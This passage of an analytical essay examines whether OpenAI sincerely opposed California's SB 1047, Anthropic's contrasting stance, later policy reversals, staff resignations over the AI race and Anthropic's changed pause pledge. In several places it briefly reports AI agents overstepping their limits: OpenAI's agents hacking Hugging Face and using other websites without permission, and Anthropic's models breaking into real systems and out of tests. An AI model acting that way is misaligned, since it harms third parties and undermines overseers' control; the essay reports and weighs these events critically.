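Part of that inference is sound. Kwon named three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported. By his description, one would give Congress's backing to the new US AI Safety Institute, another would widen access to AI research resources, and the third would fund AI education. He described the commitments in the White House's executive order as voluntary. OpenAI must have known that none of this would require developers to test models before release.

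But Kwon had argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models, not that it already did. He could believe this while knowing that current measures were weak, as long as he expected better ones in time. Saunders and Kokotajlo thought that expectation was hopeless. Anthropic (2024) gave them some support when it told Newsom on 21 August that handling these risks federally made sense in theory, but that it feared Congress would not act soon enough. Nobody has published evidence of what OpenAI's leaders privately expected from Congress that summer.

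OpenAI might also have reached its view by motivated reasoning. A policy team that expects a bill to create expense and trouble for its employer may look harder for reasons why Congress should act first than for signs that it won't. Its members would then be sincere when they recommended waiting.

In response to the two men, an OpenAI spokesperson told Business Insider that the company strongly disagreed with the "mischaracterization of our position on SB 1047" and referred the reporter to Kwon's letter. Kwon had written that letter the day before the two men wrote theirs, so he couldn't have been responding to what they said about OpenAI's knowledge or motives.

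### How Anthropic handled the same bill

Saunders and Kokotajlo contrasted OpenAI with Anthropic, which they said had raised specific concerns, asked for changes and then judged the amended bill on its merits. The comparison is useful because both companies were frontier developers in San Francisco and would have had the same duties under the bill.

Anthropic didn't support the bill in July 2024. It objected mainly to "pre-harm enforcement", which would let the state sue a company over the quality of its safety measures before any catastrophe had happened. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which measures worked best, so officials might enforce the wrong ones. It preferred to let companies write their own protocols and make them share liability if a bad one contributed to a disaster. It promised to support the bill if legislators accepted all of its amendments, and said it might or might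 not if they accepted only some.

| What Anthropic asked for in July | What the final bill contained |
|---|---|
| No new state agency for frontier models | No such agency, but a nine-member board, and some of the planned powers went to an existing agency |
| Enforcement before any harm only over failure to adopt and follow a protocol, false statements or an imminent catastrophe | Large penalties only after harm or an imminent threat, but court orders possible earlier |
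| Courts should consider the quality of a company's protocol | Included |
| No rules on the pricing of computing power | Removed |
| 15 days to report a safety incident | 72 hours |
| No identity checks on large cloud computing customers | Kept |
| No whistleblower rules for contractors | Contractors included |

In its letter to Newsom, Anthropic described the amended bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". The company now believed the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. It still worried about the audits and court orders, and about whistleblower rules it considered broad enough for people to abuse.

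Saunders and Kokotajlo made Anthropic sound a little surer than it was. Anthropic wrote that the bill "likely presents a feasible compliance burden for companies like ours". They left out the word "likely" when they quoted this, although they did say that Anthropic thought the bill was "likely beneficial on net".

They also disagreed with some of Anthropic's amendments. One would have limited whistleblower protection to reports that a company had lied about its protocol or failed to follow it. An employee who thought the protocol itself was dangerously weak would have had no protection under the bill. So Anthropic, too, openly tried to soften the bill in ways that suited it.

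Anthropic's letters show that a company in OpenAI's position could find the bill tolerable and could object to it in detail. They don't show that OpenAI was insincere. Both companies thought federal rules would be better in principle, but Anthropic doubted that Congress would act in time, while OpenAI was willing to wait, or at least said it was.

### Opponents and supporters with different interests

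Some of the bill's opponents had no obvious stake in OpenAI. Kwon took his warning about companies withholding their models from a letter by Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, which House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published. She represents part of Silicon Valley, so she had reason to care about the industry's health, but her objections went well beyond Kwon's:

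- The science of testing AI models was in its infancy, and the bill relied on government guidance that did not exist yet.
- The bill focused on hypothetical catastrophes and largely ignored harms people already suffered, such as discrimination and faked sexual images.
- Developers might stop releasing models that anyone can download and modify, because they would be liable for what other people did with them.
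- No entrepreneur would want to build a product on a model that its developer could switch off at any moment.

She expected companies to avoid California partly because Meta had just decided not to release some models in Europe. But she supported the bill's whistleblower protections. After legislators amended the bill, she and other members of Congress wrote a second letter on 19 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). They acknowledged the improvements but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct".

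Lofgren's opposition shows that someone could think SB 1047 was a bad bill without profiting from AI, so opposing it is not by itself evidence of bad faith. Kwon borrowed Lofgren's points about the economy but not her doubts about the risks. Most of her case would have been awkward for OpenAI to adopt, because she saw little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. OpenAI had a policy for dealing with that possibility, and its chief executive, as Saunders and Kokotajlo noted, had described the worst case as "lights out for all of us".

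On 9 September, current and former AI company employees came out in favour of the bill. They wrote that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, and that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for those risks and put reasonable safeguards in place, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024), which counted about 120 signatories. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* counts 113 and reports that 37 of them worked at companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta.

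The 37 matter most because they contradicted their own employers. Other signatories, such as Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah, were closer to their company's position. People who work at a frontier developer can judge better than most outsiders whether it could do the tests, and they would have lost money if the bill had damaged the business.

The 15 signers were volunteers, however, and can't speak for everyone at OpenAI. They also gave an opinion on the bill, not on why their bosses opposed it. Their signatures make it harder to believe the bill was unworkable, but Kwon had never said it was. He had said the wrong government was passing it, and an engineer who knows how to test a model has no special insight into that.

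### "The plan that we had as of 2022"

A few days after writing to Newsom, Kokotajlo told Goldman that OpenAI's opposition was "in some sense" a "betrayal of the plan that we had as of 2022". Under that plan, lawmakers would use the companies' voluntary promises about dangerous models as "inspiration and a template" for binding rules.

By the summer of 2024, companies had at least begun to make such promises. OpenAI had its Preparedness Framework and had made commitments to the White House and in Seoul. SB 1047 would have required every large developer to have a roughly similar policy, so to Kokotajlo it looked like the last part of the plan. OpenAI opposed the bill even though it had helped develop this kind of policy.

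This is close to a company meeting its own condition for making a sacrifice and then not making it. If the plan was OpenAI's, this would be strong evidence that it no longer guided the company. But Kokotajlo worked on governance, and by "we" he could have meant the whole company or a few colleagues who thought about policy and assumed that the leadership agreed with them. Goldman describes the plan as an effort by OpenAI and others in the industry, but doesn't cite a document in which OpenAI promised to support legislation based on its commitments.

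Kokotajlo doesn't specify in his summary which legislature would use the template either. Kwon could have answered that OpenAI still wanted its commitments to become federal law. Alternatively, the people who made the plan in 2022 may have had less influence by 2024 than the people who dealt with legislators. In that case, OpenAI's priorities would have changed, and Kokotajlo could fairly feel betrayed even though nobody had lied to him.

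### After the veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Brice (2024) wrote in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* that the veto followed an intense lobbying campaign by the tech industry. Senator Scott Wiener said in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that the veto was a setback for everyone who believed in oversight of massive corporations.

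He returned in 2025 with SB 53, which California State Assembly staff described as narrower than SB 1047 and "light-touch". Large developers would have to publish and follow a safety plan, issue a report with each new model and tell the state about critical incidents, but the bill set no particular standards for the plans. According to a later Assembly analysis, legislators subsequently lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million and limited some categories of reportable incident to those that caused actual harm.

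Anthropic endorsed SB 53. It repeated that federal rules would be best, but said that advances in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It had also become more critical of SB 1047. In August 2024 it had judged that the amended bill would probably do more good than harm, but it now wrote that "prescriptive technical mandates" had "plagued" the earlier effort.

OpenAI neither endorsed nor opposed SB 53 by name when it wrote to Newsom during the debate. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (2025), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked California to treat a company as complying with state rules if it signed a parallel framework, such as the EU's code of practice for AI, or made a safety agreement with a US federal agency. He said OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the EU code, which he thought already contained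 requirements similar to many of those California was considering.

His letter gives some support to the view that OpenAI really objected to a patchwork of laws, because a company that only wanted to avoid safety duties would have little reason to sign up to similar ones in Europe. OpenAI's decision to sign up also fits Saunders and Kokotajlo's claim that the company had exaggerated when it warned that it might leave the EU.

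The federal agreement option is more suspicious. OpenAI had already committed to working with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests models for national security risks. If California had accepted Lehane's proposal, OpenAI might have satisfied state law with an agreement it had helped negotiate. But he had a reasonable argument for using federal testers, who have access to secret information and security expertise that a state lacks.

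SB 53 became law, and in February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking it when the company released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance", but it could still be fined millions of dollars. Whoever is right, the dispute shows why a company might willingly make a promise but not want the state to enforce it.

### OpenAI's change of position in 2026

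On 9 September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* quotes Lehane as writing that AI which speeds up AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments". OpenAI asked Congress for testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident-reporting rules. Stanciuc's (2026) *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* reports that OpenAI also wanted companies to evaluate models before release.

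SB 1047 had contained some version of all five. OpenAI also said it would support state laws until Congress acted, which is close to what Saunders, Kokotajlo and Anthropic had argued in 2024. Kokotajlo could say OpenAI had returned to the 2022 plan.

OpenAI backed four California bills at the same time, including SB 813. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) explains that SB 813 directs the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for recognising independent organisations that can evaluate the risks of AI systems. Under SB 1047, the same agency would have written the rules for auditors. In 2024, Kwon argued that states should leave this kind of work to federal experts.

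OpenAI gave up little by supporting SB 813. The law doesn't require developers to hire the evaluators, whereas SB 1047 would have made them pay for an annual audit. Newsom also signed SB 813 on the day OpenAI announced its support, so the company can't have taken much of a risk by speaking up. Its request to Congress could have led to costlier requirements, but it didn't name a federal bill, and it left Congress to decide how dangerous a model would have to be before the rules applied and how much authority the evaluators would have.

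OpenAI admitted that it had not previously endorsed some of the four bills. It said it had reconsidered "in light of the recent jump in capabilities we have seen". This is a respectable reason. If models are becoming dangerous faster than expected, waiting for Congress is riskier, and a state law may be worth having even if a federal one would be better.

It doesn't fully account for the change, though. Kwon's letter said that states lacked the expertise and would take scarce experts away from federal agencies. More capable models don't solve either problem, and the letter did not argue that models were too weak to need binding rules. OpenAI may have decided that these drawbacks were now worth accepting, or they may never have mattered much to its decision.

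By then, OpenAI had other reasons to look cooperative. Its agents had hacked Hugging Face in July, Reuters had just reported that the agents had used more than ten other websites without permission, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. These reasons could have led OpenAI to change its public position regardless of what it had believed in 2024.

### Mistaken or insincere

Later events are better evidence of whether OpenAI's objections were correct than of whether it believed them. By September 2026 Congress had not passed a general law on AI safety, so anyone who opposed SB 1047 because they expected federal rules soon was too optimistic by at least two years. Saunders, Kokotajlo and Anthropic had all doubted that Congress would act soon. If OpenAI disagreed with them, it was wrong, but people often make honest mistakes when predicting what Congress will do.

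The veto prevented a proper test of the prediction that engineers and companies would leave California. SB 53 has not driven OpenAI out of San Francisco, but it is a much milder law. A company might accept having to publish a safety plan and still avoid a state where the attorney general could block its next model.

If OpenAI opposed SB 1047 because it favoured strong federal rules, it should have been pressing Congress for them in 2024. The bills Kwon listed were about an institute, research resources and education. OpenAI may have supported them because nothing stronger had a chance of passing. It did ask for binding rules two years later, but by then the public had learned what OpenAI's own agents could do.

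Saunders and Kokotajlo were therefore right to be suspicious, though they didn't prove that OpenAI was dishonest. OpenAI's emails from the weeks before 21 August would be much better evidence. If its policy staff discussed scarce federal experts and conflicting state laws, Kwon was probably giving Wiener the company's real reasons. If they discussed audits and lawsuits and agreed that national security would sound better, the two men's charge was accurate.

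## How incentives may shape what staff believe about winning the race

People at OpenAI could have opposed SB 1047 for self-interested reasons and still have believed everything Kwon wrote. Kokotajlo described how this might happen in an August 2024 interview with Goldman, in which he also called the company's opposition a betrayal. He said that what staff consider a reasonable view depends on what most of their colleagues think and on their own incentives. He wasn't surprised that AI companies conclude it is good for humanity if they win the race to AGI, because "that's the conclusion that is incentivized".

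Of the 2024 accounts, Kokotajlo's comes closest to alleging rationalization, though he didn't use the word or say that anyone was lying.

### Kokotajlo's argument

The argument has four steps, and Kokotajlo left the last one unspoken:

1. People at a company tend to treat a view as reasonable if most of their colleagues hold it.
2. Those colleagues have incentives, such as shares and careers, to hold some views and not others.
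3. At an AI company, the incentives favour the view that humanity will do better if that company wins.
4. The staff would therefore probably come to agree on this view even if it were false, so their agreement is weak evidence that it is true.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that humanity would be better off if a certain company won. She then learns that most of its staff think so. If they had nothing to gain, they might have an 80% chance of agreeing on the claim if it were true and a 20% chance if it were false. With shares and careers at stake, those chances might be 98% and 80%. Bayes' rule then gives these results for her belief in the claim:

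| What she learns | If staff have no stake | If staff have a stake |
|---|---|---|
| Most staff agree with the claim | 80% | 55% |
| Most staff disagree with it | 20% | 9% |

When she finds out about the stake, she should lower her estimate from 80% to 55%. She has no reason to go below the 50% she started with, because an incentive to believe something doesn't make it false. A surgeon who earns money from operations may be right that a patient needs one. Kokotajlo's argument about incentives doesn't show that the company's victory would be bad for humanity. He would need evidence about the company, its rivals or the technology to show that.

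The bottom row matters for the rest of the accounts. When people reject a belief they would profit from, their opinion is stronger evidence than a neutral person's. A single resignation is much weaker evidence than disagreement from most of the staff, since any large company will have a few dissenters whatever the truth is.

Kokotajlo also warned Goldman about groupthink. Agreement among a thousand employees would be impressive if each had studied the question alone, but if 990 of them picked up the view from the other ten, it should count as only about ten opinions.

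Departures can also leave a company with a convenient consensus, even if nobody changes their mind. Kokotajlo suspected that the 14 or so AGI safety staff who left OpenAI in 2024 shared his doubts. If they did, and the 16 who stayed did not, a group that had been almost evenly split became unanimous.

Staff at a rival company can reach the opposite conclusion about who should win. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a September 2026 blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek. Liu expected AI to match his specialised programming work within six months or a year. He wrote that other companies' models would develop even if he slowed down, so he had no choice but to join "the cruel arms race". He thought everyone should have cheap, open access to the best AI. He didn't trust OpenAI to provide that, and he especially didn't want Anthropic to control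 the most advanced systems.

Liu and someone at Anthropic could both be right by their own standards, since Liu cares most about who gets access and Anthropic's argument is mainly about preventing a catastrophe. But each has settled on a standard that supports their own employer staying in the race. We would expect this if Kokotajlo is right about incentives, but also if people choose employers who share their values.

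### What Coxon said about the two companies

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. In a thread on X he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

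He then addressed why they would build it anyway. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes him as saying that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said people at Anthropic understand the stakes well but believe that nobody else will act responsibly, so they must get there first.

The next day he went further in an interview for Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. He said it "sometimes feels like there's maybe excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, and that this can help justify pushing ahead. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors.

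These statements describe different problems, and different things would solve them:

| What Coxon said | The problem, if he is right | What might solve it |
|---|---|---|
| Many at OpenAI have not absorbed the stakes | They haven't thought enough about the danger | Clearer evidence of the danger |
| Anthropic staff think nobody else will act responsibly | They may have misjudged their rivals, or may be trapped by them | Better information about rivals, or an agreement that binds them |
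| Excessive fear of OpenAI and China can help to justify speed | Motivated reasoning or rationalization | A fair assessment of the rivals, but only if the fear really drives the decision |
| Executives and senior researchers express more fear in private | The public gets a milder account than colleagues do | More candour |
| Anthropic had not compromised safety, but competition would force companies to cut corners | Bad incentives, even for people with accurate beliefs | Rules for every company |

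Someone who has never thought hard about a danger hasn't rationalized it. They may have avoided the subject because it was unpleasant, which would be a kind of motivated reasoning, or they may just have been busy. Coxon's claim was about "many" people at OpenAI, so a few alarmed colleagues wouldn't disprove it. One alarmed colleague is Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents there and puts the risk of human extinction at 70% without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*.

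His description of Anthropic fairly summarizes the "better us than them" argument. Coxon disputed its premise that powerful AI is coming regardless. He was optimistic about coordination and thought the attack on Hugging Face had made it easier for American companies to agree on a slower pace. He was less hopeful about preventing a global race, and said that doing so might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. He wrote that a company should be extraordinarily confident that no better path exists before it tries to solve alignment at speed.

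Anthropic could answer that it would take the better path once there is one. This could be an honest strategic disagreement about what governments and rivals will do. Coxon also objected that nobody should launch such a gamble "from a private company's Slack", which doesn't depend on any forecast. Even if Anthropic's staff have judged the odds correctly, they are taking the risk on behalf of people who never agreed to it.

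He came closest to accusing his colleagues of rationalization in his remark about paranoia, which he hedged twice. Whether they were rationalizing depends on whether they feared OpenAI before they decided to hurry, and whether better news about OpenAI would slow them down.

Some fear of OpenAI is reasonable, since its agents hacked another company. But in the week Coxon resigned, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in which its own models had broken into real systems during tests. According to a list of complaints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic had written to Congress that such incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later retreated from that letter. It would be useful to ask how Anthropic's staff explained OpenAI's hack to one another. If they blamed it on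 carelessness but blamed their own models' break-ins on misconfiguration, they were judging their rival by a harsher standard.

Coxon reported that staff sounded more frightened in private than in public. If companies were exaggerating the danger to make their products seem powerful, as some sceptics suspect, their staff would sound more frightened in public. Executives who soften their language for the press may be protecting the business, or they may think nobody will listen if they sound hysterical. Either way, people who admit in private to being afraid haven't talked themselves out of believing in the danger.

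Coxon had thought Anthropic's safety efforts were sincere, and he moved there from OpenAI because of its reputation for safety. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek report based on his interview with *The Wall Street Journal*, says he had come to believe that no company could build AGI responsibly without government intervention or an industry-wide slowdown. So his account is mostly about the bad situation companies are in, and only occasionally about bad reasoning.

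Coxon's own years at OpenAI may be a better example of what Kokotajlo had in mind. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that Coxon worried about superintelligence at the time but assumed that governments would coordinate to slow things down if necessary. A friend argued that pretraining could be dangerous for the world and tried to persuade him to do something else, but he stayed. His assumption about governments was convenient for someone with an exciting job, because it meant other people would deal with the problem later. It may also have been a sensible forecast when he made it, and he hasn't called it self-deception.

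On 5 October Coxon told New York's City Council that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on its current path. *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that he described companies with a startup mindset of moving fast and fixing things later, and said that staff no longer check AI-written code very carefully. This is in some tension with his statement a month earlier that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety. He may have had OpenAI in mind, or he may have meant in September only that he had seen no deliberate decision to give up safety for speed. If standards slip without such a decision, staff don't have to justify lowering them.

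Policy staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta answered questions at the same hearing, and none could give a number for the worst-case risk. They may not have had one, but an Anthropic employee had published his own estimate four weeks earlier.

### Employees who agreed with Coxon and stayed

That employee was Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science. He replied to Coxon that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He wrote that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. He later clarified that he thought the risk from present models was low, but worried about a future superintelligence that might emerge once AI systems began improving themselves.

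Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers continue because of "commercial incentives" and because they believe they are racing less responsible rivals. He added that more senior employees are generally more concerned.

People who talk like this could still be deceiving themselves, even though they have clearly not persuaded themselves that AI is safe. If money made people deny the danger, senior staff should be the calmest, since they usually own the most shares, but Marks reports the opposite.

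But Kokotajlo's argument concerned a different belief, that it is good for humanity if one's own company wins. Fear of AI can strengthen that belief, because the more dangerous the technology is, the more it matters who builds it first. Someone could be honest about a 10% risk of extinction and still have fooled herself about whether her work reduces the risk.

Hubinger's admission that there is no plan is more informative than his estimate. The case for letting a careful company lead depends on that company having a decent chance of making superintelligence safe. An employee looking for reasons to stay would rather believe the work is on track, so Hubinger probably didn't conclude that there is no plan because it suited him. He still thinks it's worth working there, which he could defend by saying that the work is more useful while the problem remains unsolved, or that others would do it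 worse.

Marks did something similar when he mentioned commercial incentives, which people who are rationalizing tend to leave out. But knowing about a bias does little to protect against it, as researchers found when they warned negotiators about their own.

He also described the plan, "insofar as there is a plan": developers hope to make AI systems good enough at alignment that they can align their successors better than people can align today's models. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expressed a similar hope that week. Of all the possible plans, this one requires the least of an AI company, because it involves building more capable AI, which the company would want to do anyway. However, Leike and Sutskever had a version of the plan in 2023, and neither stayed at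 OpenAI to profit from it. Pachocki also called self-improving AI risky and said he favoured binding rules that would slow every company down.

Outsiders reacted very differently to these admissions. The writer Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found them more shocking than the resignation. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, concluded that they exposed "not hypocrisy but a trap". Everyone involved seems to believe the risk is real, but nobody thinks they can stop alone, because the least worried competitor would then take the lead.

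People can be in a trap like this without deceiving themselves. But someone who wanted to keep going and needed a respectable reason would also describe such a trap. The two kinds of people behave differently only when there is a way out, for example when rivals offer to slow down too.

### Sharma's letter and Turner's resignation

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, left earlier in 2026 than Coxon did. In his public resignation letter, he wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", according to Briefly's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*. He claimed that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most".

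This sounds more like weakness of will than rationalization. Someone who knowingly sets aside what matters most has kept her values but failed to act on them. She would start to rationalize if she told herself that it hadn't mattered so much. Sharma's letter is hard to use as evidence of either, because he did not name a decision in which Anthropic gave way to pressure. He wrote that the world was in peril from a series of crises, not just AI. Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation* reports that he was also proud of some of his work, including defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism that Anthropic had put into use.

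Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind on 9 June, was far more specific. His dispute was about weapons and surveillance, not superintelligence, but he attacked a belief that many safety-minded staff rely on when they stay at AI companies. They think someone with good values does more good inside the company, where they can influence decisions, than outside it. This belief applies the "better us than them" argument to one person's job.

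Turner begins *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* with promises that Google and DeepMind had made about military uses of AI. According to DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, the agreement under which Google bought the company in 2014 ruled out military use of its technology. In 2018 Hassabis, Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean and DeepMind pledged not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human control. Google's AI principles of that year also ruled out building AI for weapons.

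In February 2025 Hassabis co-wrote a post that removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from Google's principles. He later said in an interview that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner considers that claim incompatible with the post. Hassabis might have meant that Google still weighed benefits against harms and had only changed the list of forbidden uses. But an employee who had relied on that list would reasonably say that something had changed.

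In 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to allow "all lawful use" of their models. Turner wrote a 25-page proposal with contract terms and ways to enforce them, and sent it to Hassabis, who passed it on to senior policy staff. They never got back to him. A few weeks later Google signed a contract that reportedly had fewer restrictions than OpenAI's, and Turner learned of it from a group chat.

He had also tried to get Dean to threaten to resign, and assumes from the result that Dean didn't. Turner thinks that someone who has signed such a pledge can honestly explain why staying is consistent with it, say that they no longer hold it, or quit. (An unsigned summary on NeuronFeed reports that Dean left Google that August, without any confirmed connection to the contract.)

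Turner replies "What steering?" to colleagues who stay in order to steer the company. He thinks this contract may have been the clearest red line that Google's AI project will ever face, and he asks when their influence could win a binding restriction if it couldn't win even one then.

If it is worth having a place where decisions are made, the people there should sometimes get something they want. Checking whether they do is a good way to test the belief. Turner admits that Hassabis may have prevented something worse, but Turner finds this hard to believe because Google's terms were close to the worst he could imagine.

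Hassabis could reply that he was saving his influence for the arrival of AGI, which he might consider a much bigger danger than a military contract. That strategy is coherent, and Turner's case alone can't refute it. But a person can keep saving their influence forever, and if they never say what they would use it for, neither they nor anyone else can tell whether they have any. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner, writing as TurnTrout, observed that pledges of conscience "often vaporize on contact with power". He credited Anthropic with defending its red lines.

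### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, and the government labelled it a supply-chain risk, which hurt its business with other companies. Its leaders will evidently give up money for a principle, but this doesn't show whether they would give up their place in the race.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its public rules on how safe a model has to be before the company continues, once committed the company to slow down or stop if it couldn't show that the risks were under control. The third version, issued in February 2026, dropped the commitment to do so alone. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

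There is a good-faith case for the change. If a careful company pauses while a careless one is close behind, the careless one takes the lead, which may put the world in more danger. Anyone who accepted the "better us than them" argument should have been uneasy about the old pledge from the start. Anthropic may have hoped in 2023 that rivals would make equally firm promises or that governments would require them, and later seen that neither had happened. It also changed the policy openly, and nobody has shown that the conditions for a pause had been met. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since defended the change as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz.

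Anthropic already had competitors when it promised to pause, which supports a less flattering view of the change. A pledge to pause is only needed when a company is tempted to continue, and the main temptation was always going to be a rival close behind. Under the new policy, Anthropic would pause when it was well ahead, which is when it has the least to lose by pausing. The old pledge also gave outsiders a way to check whether safety came first. It is now hard to say what evidence of danger would make Anthropic stop while OpenAI was level with it.

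Anthropic's earlier history makes this case a little stronger. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises a critic's claim that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models and not push the frontier. It later released models that it said advanced the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. By the autumn of 2026 the company was saying that "you can't do safety from second place". If the critic is right about the early assurances, Anthropic's reasons changed while it kept building, which is the first of the five indicators. But an impression that investors took from a conversation is much weaker evidence than a written pledge.

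Nathan Calvin, a critic of AI companies, included the comment about second place in the list of complaints that Mowshowitz discusses. Calvin also listed $500 billion in deals for computing power and Anthropic's heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. In a long reply in October, Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled some things better, including the comment and the letter to Congress, but he treated the spending as ordinary business.

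His main defence was what he calls the "race to the top", the idea that a company which shows how to build AI responsibly raises the standard for everyone. He wrote that this works much better if the company is at the frontier. He said Anthropic's costly choices for safety in the past year far outweighed Calvin's list. Those choices included the dispute with the Pentagon, strict safeguards against biological weapons, support for SB 53 and a delay in releasing its powerful Mythos model.

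Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic gave up a lot by making these choices, though he thinks other considerations forced several of them. The choices are good evidence that Anthropic's talk of safety isn't only marketing, but they are weaker evidence on Kokotajlo's question, because a company can make all of these sacrifices and stay at the front. Even delaying a release mainly reduces sales, since the company can keep using the model for its own research. The pledge to pause was different because Anthropic could have lost the lead by keeping it.

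### The pauses and "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Both companies did pause some of their work in the summer of 2026, after their models broke out of tests. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run. Anthropic wrote at the end of August that it had halted its external cybersecurity tests and suspended its riskier training exercises for several weeks. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

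Each company paused without waiting for the other to agree, so fear of a rival didn't prevent every kind of pause. A generous reading is that the companies found a problem, accepted a delay and fixed what they could before continuing. A sceptic would point out that they acted after highly embarrassing incidents, and that the pauses were short and partial. Nolan reports that on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. A few weeks' delay is also weak evidence of whether either company would accept a delay of a year.

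Anthropic's promise to put safety over speed depends on how often its leaders think the two are in tension. Nolan notes that executives at both companies have argued that safety and capability don't inherently conflict, because more powerful models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time. They may be right about the models, but the belief is also very convenient because it gives them fewer reasons to slow down.

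On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, having the industry coordinate how fast it moves, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Amodei also said of Coxon, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, criticized the essay as a plan to keep building.

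If Amodei sincerely thinks that rivals force Anthropic to hurry, he ought to propose this. Someone forced to hurry should want everyone to slow down together, and the outside evaluators would make it harder for Anthropic to hide problems. Sam Altman promised to match that commitment.

The proposal would also have suited an executive who only wanted to look responsible. Anthropic had just had a very public resignation and was preparing to sell shares. The steps that would slow the company down depended on others cooperating, and China soon dismissed the American executives' concerns as "fearmongering". If nobody else cooperates, Anthropic can carry on as before and say that it tried. Some supporters of faster AI development suspected that the proposal was meant to win regulations that favour the biggest companies.

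Anthropic's requests to legislators are more revealing than the essay, since legislators could bind its rivals as well. It shared a draft bill with Congress that Calvin said would override significant parts of state law and make it extremely difficult for the federal government to block a company's AI systems. Calvin acknowledged that the draft also had good provisions, and Mowshowitz thought it was stronger in some ways and weaker in others than the bill it was based on. Amodei again conceded that Anthropic could have handled this better. A company that wanted someone to be able to slow the whole industry down would have little reason to make blocking AI systems so difficult, unless it distrusted the officials who would have that power.

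An agreement between the companies would be a better test. If OpenAI and Google accepted a slower pace that Anthropic could verify, Amodei would lose his main reason for hurrying, at least until a Chinese company caught up.

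## How far the former employees are reliable witnesses

Former employees can deceive themselves too. Someone who has publicly quit a well-paid job will want to believe that she had to, and nothing in Kunda's research suggests that people who worry about AI are better than executives at noticing their own bias. How much to trust them also depends on the claim, since a former employee can be more reliable about what happened in her team than about what her chief executive was thinking.

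### What they could see

Kokotajlo admitted to Goldman that he had no behind-the-scenes access during the 2023 board crisis. He said it felt as if Altman and Brockman had been "consolidating power" since then. This is useful evidence of how OpenAI felt to a governance researcher, but not of what Altman intended. He also said that people who focused on AGI safety were being "increasingly marginalized". He could have seen this himself until he left in April 2024, but he was speaking in August and presumably relied on friends who still worked there for what happened in between.

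Even people inside OpenAI may have known little about its safety procedures. One former employee wrote to Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, that details of the procedures were "very siloed", adding, "I could never really tell what we had promised". The siloing this employee complained of also limits what former staff can tell outsiders, because a researcher who couldn't find out whether the company had kept a promise can't testify that executives broke it and then explained it away.

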